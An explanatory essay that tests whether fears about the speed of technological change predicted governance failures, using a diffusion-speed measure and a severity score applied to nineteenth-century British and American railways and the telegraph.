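# Did fears about the speed of technological change predict which technologies escaped control?

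## The worry that technology outruns control, and how to test it

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to control it. Lawyers and sociologists have made the claim about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and many now make it about artificial intelligence. It is partly a description, that law comes late, and partly a forecast, that a technology that arrives fast is more likely to escape control and do great harm. The description is easy to illustrate with a few late statutes. The forecast is harder to test because that requires a record of the technologies that arrived fast and did little harm, and people seldom write those up. The main cases for such a test are railways, the telegraph, radio, synthetic chemicals, high-frequency trading (buying and selling securities by computer in fractions of a second)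 and social media.

### A century of the same complaint

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the worry that technology outruns control its classic form in 1922. He separated material culture (houses, machines, factories) from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and governments people use to adjust to it. He argued that material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, which he called cultural lag.

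Ogburn also tried to measure the lag. He reckoned that industrial accidents in the United States had become common enough by 1850–70 to call for workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers almost automatically instead of leaving them to sue their employers. Few states adopted such laws until about 1915, so the lag was roughly half a century. He applied the fatal accident rate of 1913, about one death a year per thousand men employed, to the earlier decades and estimated 300,000 deaths between 1870 and 1910.

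This founding example is weaker support for the pacing problem than it seems. Ogburn himself pointed out that American industry grew gradually. Germany had a remedy in 1884, and Ogburn concluded that ignorance of it did not cause the American delay. The causes he listed included legislatures that met only every two years and a conflict of interest, since workers suffered the accidents but the society that had to make the laws included the people who would pay. Once the states began to act, nearly all the industrial ones did so within five years.

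Cultural lag was a popular idea from the 1920s through the 1950s, but *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* recounts that critics soundly attacked it as subjective. Measuring a lag requires first deciding when the law *ought* to have changed. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that talk of lag presents judgements as if they were statements about a sequence in time. The criticism is fair, and any test of the pacing problem has to answer it.

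The idea persisted despite its critics. The philosopher John Dewey wrote in 1935 that industrial habits had changed fastest, politics more slowly, and that law had "lagged even more" (quoted in Scheuerman, *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed*). In *Future Shock* (1970), the writer Alvin Toffler focused on individuals rather than institutions, arguing that too much change in too short a time leaves people disoriented and cut off from their own culture. He wanted new social and personal regulators to shape the rate of change.

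David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated the worry more exactly in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", in a passage Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Adam Thierer, in a 2018 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to political control of technology, calls this Collingridge dilemma in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem. That reading leaves out entrenchment, the way an economy builds itself around a technology, which Collingridge thought made control costly. The warning signs he listed were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing,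 big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. Few of these are quick to build, so a reader of Collingridge could reasonably fear slow technologies more than fast ones.

The modern version of the worry is that technology changes faster than the institutions that govern it. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", and he mostly welcomed the result. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert did not welcome it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which did much to establish the phrase "pacing problem". Gary Marchant's chapter argues that lawmakers write rules for a static world and that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. Part of this slowness is by design. Stanford CIS (2008), the university's internet law centre,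 observed that judges apply old precedents to new facts and legislatures deliberate to curb passion and overreaction, which works well as long as change is incremental.

Some of Marchant's examples fit the thesis poorly, though. In 1990 the US Congress tied a scale of obligations for polluted areas to the ozone limit then in force, even though the same statute required the regulator to review that limit periodically. When the regulator changed the limit in 1997, the scale stopped making sense. This happened because Congress had ignored its own timetable, not because technology had outpaced the law. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Regulators came to regard it as unworkable, but Congress didn't amend it until 1996. The pace of science doesn't explain why Congress left the rule alone for decades after its defects were plain.

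### Other reasons for late law

The main objection to the pacing problem, based on cases like these, is that law is often late because somebody profits from the delay or because nobody yet understands the harm. Either can happen whether technology is changing quickly or slowly.

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses criticises the picture of a race, which treats "law" and "technology" as two objects at measurable points along a track. She replaces it with four distinct problems: a new technology may need its own law, people may be uncertain how existing law applies to it, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or a rule may rest on a fact that is no longer true. Many inventions, such as her example of the electric can opener, raise none of these problems. Others raise questions that matter to the parties but endanger nobody, such as whether software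 counts as goods or a service under commercial law. A law can therefore be out of date without the technology being dangerous, so a count of outdated statutes would not show that anything had escaped control.

Her railway figures show the effect of companies' financial interests. In 1890 American railroads had access to brakes and automatic couplers that would have protected many of their workers, yet only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. Courts at the time treated employees as having accepted the risks of the job, so the companies had little incentive to pay for the equipment until Congress required it in 1893. The speed of the railways' spread does not explain why five in six new cars lacked train brakes.

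Collingridge also gave self-interest and ignorance a large role. As Genus and Stirling describe his account, expertise goes wrong when rich organisations fund the experts who suit them, a few authorities dominate a field, and official secrecy shields key facts from criticism. They mention Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set the threshold for safe exposure wrongly.

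A more radical reply denies that technology can outrun society at all. The Technology Liberation Front's *three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) uses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that society's capacity to adapt is the main limit on how fast people adopt new things. If so, rapid spread is a sign that adaptation was easy, and fast technologies should be no more dangerous than slow ones, perhaps less. The argument is weak because it treats society as a single group. The people who buy a product are often not the people it harms, and buyers' readiness to adopt it is no evidence that regulators are ready to police it.

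Others think the danger lies in the response to new technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds a recurring sequence of wonder, fear and hasty legislation from the printing press onwards, and argues that the general law of fraud, injury and contract already copes with most inventions. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, sets out the view that law can keep up because it is itself a social technology for regulating human behaviour, and that lawyers often deliberately wait for an invention to mature. Dickinson's argument can be tested because it implies that most alarms about new technology should turn out to be false alarms, meaning warnings of serious harm that later evidence showed to be unfounded.

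### Four things called speed

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "speed", which writers on the pacing problem use for at least four quantities.

| Kind of speed | What it measures | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion speed | How quickly a technology spreads through its eventual users | Years |
| Speed of improvement | How quickly the technology gets better or cheaper | Doubling time |
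| Operating speed | How quickly the technology acts once in use | Microseconds, for a trading program |
| Onset of harm | How soon damage becomes visible after exposure (the latency of harm) | Minutes to decades |

Marchant's evidence of acceleration is mostly about improvement: transistors per chip, the cost of reading DNA, the number of patents. Thierer is writing about diffusion when he describes citizens who quickly take up new tools and then expect better ones. A discussion of computer systems published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2020) recalls Facebook's early motto, "Move fast and break things", and then turns to a different kind of speed, that of processing.

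These quantities vary independently. A technology can improve every year and find few users, or spread for decades without changing much. A trading program acts in microseconds whether one firm uses it or a thousand. Contrary to the usual worry about speed, a technology is safer when its harm appears quickly. A boiler that explodes in its first week prompts an inquiry the next week, but a dust that causes cancer after thirty years causes no visible illness while sales grow, and by the time doctors see the first cases, most of the eventual victims may already have breathed it in.

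So a technology's pace means little until it is compared with its correction time, the time people need to notice a harm, decide on a remedy and put it into effect. Collingridge raised a similar idea when he asked how long it takes to discover and remedy a mistaken decision, and economists have since modeled the comparison. The test still starts with diffusion speed, because that is what people usually mean when they say a technology is moving too fast, and because historians can measure it for canals as well as websites.

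### Growth duration

The spread of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, steep in the middle, then flat as the last users join. The simplest such curve is the logistic. If *f* is the share of its eventual spread that the technology has reached by year *t*, then

*f*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the year in which it reaches half its final level and *b* is the steepness of the curve, per year. Rearranging gives

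ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *b*(*t* − *t*₀).

At 10% the left side is ln(1/9), or −ln 9. At 90% it is ln 9. The two dates therefore lie 2 ln 9 / *b* apart, and since 2 ln 9 equals ln 81,

growth duration = ln(81) / *b* ≈ 4.39 / *b*.

Growth duration is the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual spread, so a short duration means fast diffusion. If *b* = 0.16, the duration is 4.39 / 0.16, or about 27.5 years. In its early years, such a technology grows by about 17% a year and doubles about every four years and four months. If *b* = 0.5, the duration is just under nine years.

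The measure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on what one counts, since miles of track, passengers and towns with a station can give three different answers for the same railway. Second, and more seriously, it depends on the final level, which nobody knows until growth has stopped. While a technology is still spreading, the duration is therefore as much a guess about that level as a measurement, which limits its use as an early warning.

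### What counts as a failure

A governance failure is large harm that happens in one of two ways. In a failure by overrun, the harm outran every control in place, and most of it happened before anyone could have recognised it and acted. In a failure by neglect, people knew of the danger and a workable remedy but did not apply it, and the harm continued.

We can distinguish overrun from neglect by finding the date by which both the danger and a workable remedy were public knowledge, then adding five years, a fair allowance for a legislature to act and an industry to comply. A remedy is workable if some country had adopted it or somebody had shown that it worked in practice. Harm before the cutoff counts as overrun and harm after it as neglect, and we classify the failure by whichever accounts for more of the harm. This answers Mills because the cutoff depends on what people had already done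 somewhere, rather than on an opinion about when the law should have changed.

The severity score then rates the size of the harm.

| Score | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0: no notable control failure | Fewer than 100 deaths, a loss below 0.1% of a year's national output, and no nationwide breakdown |
| 1: limited | 100 to 999 deaths; or a loss of 0.1% to 1% of output; or a nationwide breakdown of a service or market that existing controls did not prevent |
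| 2: serious | 1,000 to 99,999 deaths; or a loss of more than 1% and up to 10% of output |
| 3: very large or irreversible | 100,000 deaths or more; or a loss above 10% of output; or damage to health or nature, in more than one country, that no known measure can undo within fifty years |

A technology needs to meet only one of the conditions for a score of 1, 2 or 3, and it gets the highest score it qualifies for. Ten permanent injuries count as one death. "Output" means the output of the worst-hit country, and a loss that reverses within days does not count. Harm counts only if an official inquiry, a court or a published study attributes it to the technology. Of that harm, only the part that the remedy would have prevented counts, or all of it if nobody has found a remedy. If estimates differ, the score is based on the middle of the range. Only scores of 2 and 3 are governance failures.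 The thresholds are conventions, and others would work as well, provided that nobody changes them after seeing the results.

Ogburn's example of workplace accidents shows how the rules apply. Germany had its compensation scheme in 1884, so the line falls in 1889. On the census figures that Ogburn used, roughly seven in ten of the 300,000 deaths came after that line, which makes this a failure by neglect. It is uncertain how many of those deaths compensation would have prevented. In a group of iron and steel plants, the severity of accidents fell by about a quarter between 1912 and 1917, as the new laws came in, though the laws were not the only cause. If a quarter of the 300,000 deaths were preventable, that would be 75,000 deaths, which gives a score of 2. Any preventable share from 1% to 33% gives the same score.

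The distinction between overrun and neglect matters because speed explains overrun far better than it explains neglect. If a technology reaches most of its users before its harm shows, speed is a large part of what went wrong, and slower spread would have saved people. Once the danger and the remedy are both known, faster growth adds to the harm done in each year of delay but does not explain the delay. Explaining the delay requires looking at who would have paid for the remedy and who had the power to refuse it. Speed can contribute to neglect only indirectly. A technology that spreads fast may be deeply entrenched by the time anyone proposes a remedy, which makes the remedy more expensive and increases resistance to it, but a slow technology with a long head start becomes entrenched too.

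### The two-by-two test

With speed and failure both defined, every technology falls into one of four boxes.

| | Governance failure (score 2 or 3) | No governance failure (score 0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** (growth duration below the median of the set) | A | B |
| **Slow** (growth duration at or above the median) | C | D |

If the pacing problem's forecast is right, the failure rate among fast technologies, A / (A + B), should clearly exceed the rate among slow ones, C / (C + D). The failures in box A should also be mostly overruns. If they were mostly neglect, the rates could still match the forecast, but not for the reason it gives.

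A list of famous disasters fills only the left-hand column, so it cannot give a failure rate. Suppose someone collects ten technological disasters and finds that eight involved fast technologies. If another ninety technologies had no disaster, and seventy-two of those were fast, then 8 of 80 fast technologies failed, as did 2 of 20 slow ones. Both rates are 10%, so speed did not predict failure in this example. Eight of the ten disasters involved fast technologies only because 80% of all the technologies were fast.

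The test therefore needs comparison cases, including fast technologies that did little harm and slow ones that did much. Hand-picked cases can refute the rule that fast technologies are always dangerous, but they can't show how strong the tendency is, because the number of exceptions found depends on how hard someone looked for them. Measuring the tendency requires a list of technologies compiled without regard to harm, such as the datasets economists keep on the diffusion of technologies. It also requires a measure such as the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher on an indicator than a randomly chosen non-failure.

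The test has to measure fears separately from speed, because people may have worried about slow technologies and ignored fast ones. Their warnings could then fail as predictions even if speed is dangerous. The test therefore needs four facts about each technology: its growth duration, whether contemporaries warned about its speed, the type of failure if there was one, and the severity score.

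## Railways, 1830 to 1910

Every new railway in Britain needed its own Act of Parliament, so the mileage Parliament authorised shows how fast promoters wanted the network to grow. Between 1822 and 1830 it authorised a little over 300 miles, according to the yearly series in FRED's *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*. One of those lines, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. In trials the year before, the locomotive *Rocket* pulled loads at up to 25 miles an hour and ran at 35 without them, according to Fyfe's *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830*. Parliament authorised another 1,500 miles during an investment boom in 1836 and 1837. In the next boom, the Railway Mania, it authorised 2,816 miles in 1845, 4,540 in 1846 and 1,295 in 1847.

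Construction came more slowly. The lines in service grew by about 20% a year, from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,621 in 1850 (Odlyzko, 2012, *The Railway Mania*). *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) cites an estimate of about 20,000 miles for Britain's eventual network. By that estimate, only a third of it existed in 1850.

The American network also grew in bursts over a long period. *Time for a Change* (Grubler 1997) reports that it took 55 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its greatest length, with a midpoint in 1891, so it passed 10% in about 1863 and 90% in about 1918. This implies early growth of roughly 8% a year. The network had already peaked when Grubler wrote, so this figure does not depend on a guess about its final length.

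### Fear of fast trains and fear of fast change

Railways frightened people for many reasons besides speed. In *The Neuroses of the Railway*, the historian Ralph Harrington finds in these fears a common belief that railways were unnatural, at odds with the countryside, traditional communities, and the human mind and body.

The best-known fear about railways is that train travel would damage people's health, but the most famous evidence of that fear is probably false. The Royal Bavarian medical college supposedly warned in about 1835 that train travel would cause "delirium furiosum" in passengers, and that onlookers needed a six-foot fence to protect them. *Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994) traces the story through generations of historians who cited one another. Nobody has found the document, and an archive in Nuremberg concluded that it never existed, but Gizmodo has retold the story as fact.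 The Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke used it to ridicule southern Germans and Hitler used it in *Mein Kampf* to mock experts, so its usefulness may explain why it has lasted.

A similar remark, that passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe and would die, is usually attributed to Dionysius Lardner, a professor in London. Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia*, a blog column and a weak source, reports that there is no record that he held this opinion. Lardner seems to have attracted such stories. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* discusses another, that he had proved steamships could not cross the Atlantic.

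Some doctors did worry about railways, but the documented cases are milder. *Railway Wonders of the World* recounts that doctors shared a popular dread of tunnels. In 1837 two medical men joined a party inspecting the Primrose Hill tunnel in London and found it no more dangerous than open track or a turnpike road. Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* reported that Dr Edward Smith, a physician at a London chest hospital, later rode in all three classes of carriage and on the engine at various speeds to measure the effect on his breathing and pulse. Both inquiries were reasonable because the risks were not yet settled.

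During the Railway Mania, the prime minister, Robert Peel, told Parliament that building so many lines at once would drive up wages and prices and divert capital from everything else. He doubted "whether it would be for the public benefit" to encourage this. His concern was the rate of building rather than the speed of trains, and it is close to the modern pacing problem.

The government's inspectors were the ones who were right to worry about the speed of trains. They feared that trains had become too fast and heavy to stop in time.

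### Remedies in use by 1856

Early railways tried to keep trains apart by time-interval working, in which staff held each train at a station until a set time, generally five minutes, had passed since the last one left. The method failed whenever the first train broke down or the second was faster. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have Occurred on Railways*, written by the government department that inspected railways, describes several such collisions in 1856. On the Chester and Holyhead line, a goods train set out on a 14-mile run at 20 miles an hour, and a mail train followed 17 minutes later at 40. At those speeds the mail train would catch up a little over 11 miles out, which is about where the two collided.

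Engineers had three main remedies for accidents of this sort:

- Block signalling puts a distance between trains instead of a time. Signalmen divide the line into sections and use the electric telegraph to report when a train has left one, and they let no other train in until then.
- Interlocking connects signals mechanically to points, the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another, so that a signalman cannot wave a train on over points set the wrong way.
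- Continuous brakes work on the whole train from one place. The automatic kind, which came later, also applies itself if the train comes apart.

Block signalling and a continuous brake were both in use by 1856. The inspectors found collisions "much less frequent" under block working, although three had happened that year, one because a telegraph clerk forgot about a train. Several railways were making limited use of a continuous brake designed by a Mr Newall. The inspectors judged that most of the collisions would have been avoided if drivers had been able to stop within three or four hundred yards. The Board of Trade had been pressing companies about brakes since 1844. After ten accidents at points in a single year, the inspectors also wanted companies to hold or lock their points and attach signals to them.

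The Board of Trade could do little more than press railway companies to improve safety. The Office of Rail and Road, the present regulator, describes the Board's powers in its history *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015). The Act of 1840 required companies to give a month's notice before opening a line and created the first inspector. An Act of 1842 let the Board postpone an opening on safety grounds, and an Act of 1871 gave inspectors formal powers to investigate accidents and recommend precautions. Once a line was open, the company could run it as it liked.

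Advice alone had some effect. An official report of February 1842, reproduced in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, lists 17 collisions between trains travelling the same way in the eight months to April 1841 and five in the next nine months. The officials credited the fixed signals, better tail lamps and proper timetables that their inspector had recommended. They were judging their own work over a short period, but the fall was large and came barely a decade after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened.

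The inspectors also opposed compulsion. In their report for 1856, they argued that a railway was too complicated to run by statute, that interference would relieve managers of responsibility, and that shareholders already had a reason to want safety because companies had to compensate injured passengers. They also treated the pace of change as a reason not to legislate, arguing that "fresh improvements are being daily introduced" and that a standard fixed by law would hold them back. This argument had some force in 1857, when better brakes were still to come, but it weakened each year as the block system proved itself. The inspectors' own figures also counted against it. Only seven of the 71 accidents they had investigated involved circumstances that nobody could have guarded against, and they blamed most of the rest on managers' "negligence or false economy".

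Fast growth did make the remedies harder to adopt. Railways constantly exchanged carriages and wagons, so a new brake or coupling was of limited use until many companies had fitted it to a very large number of vehicles. Collingridge worried about this kind of entrenchment. But Britain had built well under half of its eventual network by then, and each year of waiting added more vehicles to convert.

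### Armagh

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday school children stalled near the top of a long hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The railway official in charge had the train divided so that the engine could take the front part on first. When the driver eased back before starting, he bumped the ten carriages left behind, and they began to roll. They ran about a mile and a half downhill into the next train, which had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. By 8 July, the date of the Board of Trade's report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under.

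The inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, blamed the official first. But the excursion train had a continuous brake that was not automatic, so it stopped working on the rear carriages when the crew uncoupled them. An automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. Block working would have kept the second train at the station and made the crash much less severe. The Board could refuse permission to open a new line, and for many years it had made block working a condition, but this line had opened in 1864, before that rule.

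A week after the report, a member of Parliament asked the responsible minister about the company. According to Hansard, the record of debates, the minister replied that the company used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles and owned no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. The Board also recommended a guard's brake vehicle at the tail of every train, but the minister said the Board had no power to enforce this.

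Within months, Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which gave the Board the power to order block signalling, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines.

| Remedy | State of the remedy in 1856 | Compulsion on existing lines | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block signalling | In use on several lines | 1889 | At least 33 years |
| Continuous brakes | In limited use on several railways | 1889 (automatic type) | At least 33 years, less for the automatic type |
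| Locked points linked to signals | Recommended by inspectors | 1889 | 33 years from the recommendation |

The legislature could evidently act fast after 78 people died in one morning. Railway accidents had killed far more people than that every year, but mostly one at a time, and most of the dead were not passengers. Companies reported 142 workers and 27 passengers killed in 1856. The Office of Rail and Road gives 788 workers killed in 1874 and 734 in 1887, and says inspectors gained the power to investigate accidents to staff only in 1900.

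### The same technology in the United States

American railways used much the same technology as British railways under weaker controls, and their workers died at more than twice the British rate. Mark Aldrich, an economic historian of workplace safety, compares the two countries in three different years.

| Deaths per thousand workers a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, all railway workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
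| United States, all railway workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| Britain, train crews and shunters | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| United States, train crews | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| – of which from coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| – of which from working brakes | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |

Coupling and braking were deadly because men had to step between moving freight cars to join them and ride on the cars to turn the brakes by hand. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and train brakes. Between 1889 and 1901 the death rate from coupling fell by 55% and the rate from braking by 38%. The equipment also made railways more productive, and companies had begun fitting it after 1888, so the law was not the only cause of the decline.

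The Act did not deal with causes of death among train crews other than those two, and deaths from these other causes rose from 3.54 per thousand in 1889 to 4.54 in 1901. The law seems to have reduced only the dangers it named.

Congress was not especially slow over couplers and brakes. Aldrich dates both the automatic coupler and an air brake that worked on long freight trains to about 1887, so Congress passed the law about six years after they were developed. Signalling is a clearer case of neglect. By 1901 Britain had used the block system for at least 45 years, but American companies still used few signals of any kind.

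The two countries differed in more than regulation, so the gap in their death rates does not measure regulation's effect. American railways carried mainly freight, which was more dangerous to handle than passengers. Distances were long, traffic was thin and wages were high, so companies built light track and saved on equipment. Under American law, companies also paid little when workers died. Courts usually refused damages if a worker had accepted the risk or a colleague had caused the accident, and surveys from about 1900 found that only around half of the families of workers killed recovered anything, on average about half a year's pay. A federal liability law of 1908 raised the typical cost of a death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and the fatality rate fell steadily after 1910.

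Railways adopted new safety measures whenever a state looked ready to regulate, but mainly for passengers, according to John Williams-Searle's review of Aldrich's book *Death Rode the Rails*. The public paid little attention to the "little accident" that killed one worker or trespasser. In both countries, the victims' lack of influence explains the delay better than the pace of technology does.

### The Railway Mania

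The Mania was a different kind of failure, and speed had more to do with it. Parliament faced 210 railway bills in the 1845 session and 508 in the 1846 session. It split the work among five-member committees, 46 in 1845 and 67 in 1846. It had to put up temporary wooden rooms to house them, according to UK Parliament's *Fire and steam*. In 1845 the median committee sat for eight working days to decide on its whole group of bills.

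Scrutiny failed mostly because of vote trading rather than haste, according to Esteves and Geisler Mesevage. The committees approved 51% of the companies in the first year and 49% in the second, although the number of bills per committee had risen from under five to more than seven. The rules kept members off any committee judging a railway in which they or their constituents had an interest, but a member could still support a colleague's railway in one committee while the colleague supported his in another. By comparing members who could trade votes with those who could not, Esteves and Geisler Mesevage estimate that such deals account for nearly a quarter of the approvals. The companies that benefited were later worth less than others, and investors lost between a third of one per cent and one per cent of a year's national output as a result. Peel saw it happening, and complained privately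 of members ready to vote though few "had read a word of the evidence".

Total losses were much larger. The leading index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, though part of the fall only reversed the boom, in which share prices had doubled, according to the research summary Railway Mania. Odlyzko rejects the popular explanation that fraud caused the collapse. Promoters had promised lines costing about £20,000 a mile and earning £2,000 a mile each year. The new lines cost 50% to 100% more, and most seem to have earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile.

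Investors and legislators committed themselves to the second wave of railways before they could see how the first part of it performed, which is the sort of overrun that the pacing problem predicts. Average revenue per mile for the whole industry showed no sign of trouble while Parliament was approving most of the new lines. It was £3,280 in 1844, £3,470 in 1845 and £3,300 in 1846. Revenue dropped to £2,870 in 1847 and £2,100 in 1849, as the new lines opened. By then Parliament had authorised more than 8,600 miles.

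There were other causes too. Atta-Darkua, Bruner and Miller (2024), in *Investor reactions to legislative liberalization and the run-up in British share prices*, find that 58.7% of the rise in railway shares came around news of liberalising laws. One of these was the Railway Act of 1844, which ministers had weakened under pressure from the companies. This is an association, but it suggests that government helped to create the rush it then struggled to handle. Campbell and Turner, in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that established companies expanded to defend their territory. This may have been sensible for each company but still left the country with too many lines. The economist Mark Casson estimates that 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have served Britain as well as the 20,000 it built, though Odlyzko points out that this is hindsight.

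The severity score counts only losses that better control would have prevented. The only published estimate of such losses is for vote trading, at a third of one per cent to one per cent of output, and it gives the Railway Mania a score of 1. The score does not use the fall in share prices, because much of that fall moved money from late buyers to early sellers.

### Scoring the railways

Deaths give a higher score. The inspectors published the danger and workable remedies in February 1857, so with the five-year allowance, preventable deaths count as neglect rather than overrun from 1862. Suppose that an average of 500 British railway workers died each year from then until 1889, or 13,500 in all. This is a cautious figure, since 788 died in 1874 and 734 in 1887. In 1856 about 18% of the workers killed had died in accidents to trains, which signals and brakes can prevent, and the same share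 of 13,500 is roughly 2,400. Preventing about two-fifths of these deaths would have been enough to pass the threshold of 1,000 for a score of 2, before counting any passengers or Americans. A score of 3 would take 100,000 preventable deaths, a third of Ogburn's total for all American industry over forty years, and signals and brakes could hardly have saved so many people. Far fewer people died before 1862, when the network was smaller, so the failure was mainly one of neglect.

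Railways had a growth duration of 55 years, measured on the American network. Contemporaries warned about the speed of both the trains and the construction. The failure was one of neglect, and railways score 2 for severity.

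## The telegraph, 1844 to 1914

The electric telegraph carried messages as coded pulses of current along a wire. Samuel Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844, and over the next two decades companies and governments strung wires across Europe and North America, often beside the railways, which used the telegraph for signalling. A message could now travel faster than any train on land, but it still had to cross the sea by ship.

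News took 7 to 15 days to travel between Britain and the United States until 28 July 1866, when a cable under the Atlantic cut the delay to about a day. Engineers had needed five attempts over almost ten years (Steinwender 2018, *Real Effects of Information Frictions*). A cable laid in 1858 worked for a few weeks. Queen Victoria used it to send President Buchanan a 98-word greeting, which took sixteen and a half hours to transmit (American Heritage, *1858 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago*). When the line went dead on 1 September, some people suspected the whole thing had been faked.

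Even when the telegraph worked, it was slower than its reputation. In November 1866 the US Secretary of State, William Seward, sent his first coded message over the new cable. It took more than six hours to transmit and picked up more than 35 errors, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *1866* (2024). It cost $19,540.50, according to Steury's 2004 review of *Under the Wire*, David Nickles's history of telegraphic diplomacy. Local delivery could use up the time that the wire saved. Johnston's *The Telegraphic Revolution* describes an 1859 telegram asking a Bavarian official to meet the king's train, due at Augsburg station 55 minutes later. The messenger took twenty minutes to cover the 1.6 kilometres to the official's house, then had to wait another ten minutes.

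The network grew slowly. Grubler finds that the American telegraph grew together with the railways, which gives it the same growth duration of 55 years. Messages multiplied much faster than lines. According to *Progress of the Telegraph*, French traffic rose from 9,014 despatches in 1851 to 463,973 in 1858, or about 76% a year. A logistic curve with that early growth would have a duration of only eight years, but seven years of growth from almost nothing are a poor guide to the final level. The 55-year figure is safer, although it really describes the railways. The telegraph therefore spread slowly, although it carried messages quickly, and most of the people who complained about its speed meant the speed of the messages.

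### "Too fast for the truth"

Much of the press celebrated the 1858 cable. One writer, in an article in the Walt Whitman Archive, expected it to be "a civilizer and a peace maker". But on 19 August the *New York Times* called the news it brought "superficial, sudden, unsifted, too fast for the truth", as quoted on the web page *Too fast for the truth*. Another writer that year, in a clipping collected by Pessimists Archive, asked why New Yorkers needed to know a day sooner "that Jones smashed the nose of Thompson in Congress". The same writer doubted that cotton speculators made more money by learning prices in five minutes instead of five days.

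The American physician George Beard turned the worry into a medical theory in *American Nervousness* (1881). He blamed modern civilisation for a shortage of "nerve-force", which he said caused exhaustion, headaches and even hay fever. The telegraph was one of five things he thought set modern civilisation apart, along with steam power, periodicals, the sciences and "the mental activity of women". The theory could not have shown that the telegraph did any harm, because all five had arrived together and nobody could measure nerve-force.

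Diplomats had a more specific complaint. Looking back, they said the old delays had given them time to explore alternatives and let tempers cool. *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century* (Nicholls, 2009) explains that British ministers in Japan had to rely on their own judgement when letters took over four months to travel to Britain and back. Once the telegraph arrived, foreign ministries could send instructions and demand reports constantly. Diplomats lost some of their independence as a result, so they had a personal interest in complaining. Steury thinks Nickles takes the complaint too seriously, since diplomats soon adjusted and governments still thought twice before ignoring a senior ambassador.

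### Faster news and the cotton trade

Steinwender used newspapers from New York and Liverpool to reconstruct cotton prices, shipments and the age of the latest foreign news on 604 working days, from a year before the 1866 transatlantic cable to a year after it. Cotton suits this comparison because it made up more than half of American exports and both exchanges graded it in the same way. The cable's timing also helps, because merchants could not have prepared for it. So many attempts had failed that nobody could have predicted the date of success, which depended partly on the weather.

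| New York to Liverpool cotton trade | Year before the cable | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of news, working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Average price gap, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Variance of the price gap | 3.36 | 0.25 |
| Average exports, bales a day | 460 | 632 |

The average gap fell by 35% and its variance by 93%. Trade might have been settling down anyway, because the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin. Steinwender adjusted for cotton supply and transport costs, which made little difference to the fall in the average gap. Steinwender also looked at smaller changes in delay, since bad weather sometimes held up the steamships before the cable, and the cable itself sometimes broke. In both periods prices diverged more when news was older, which a general recovery from the war would not explain.

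Faster news also changed how much cotton merchants shipped, so it did more than move profits from slow traders to quick ones. A merchant who doesn't know that Liverpool is short of cotton sends too little. The resulting loss grows with the square of the price gap, and

average of (gap²) = (average gap)² + variance of the gap,

so steadier prices are worth money even if the average gap hardly moves. Steinwender puts the gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, about three-quarters of it from the lower variance. The estimate rests on a model and covers one commodity, but it leaves out longer-term benefits such as better use of ships.

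### Monopoly and the news

Western Union absorbed its two largest American rivals in 1866 and dominated the national network from then on. It worked closely with the Associated Press, a group of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news by wire. Members got national and foreign news cheaply, while other newspapers had to pay for their own reporters and telegrams. City Journal's *When New York Became the U.S. Media Capital* reports that the big New York dailies dominated national news even before the Civil War, to the annoyance of the *Philadelphia Inquirer*.

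An undated newspaper attack, reproduced in the American Historical Association's *The Telegraph Its Abuses*, criticized the telegraph companies' commercial motive. They earned more by sending more words, true or false, and sensational newspapers were good customers. The writer feared that the telegraph could "bring upon us a war at pleasure" and elect almost anyone president, but thought it would do much good in honest hands. The complaint was therefore about who ran it and how they made their money.

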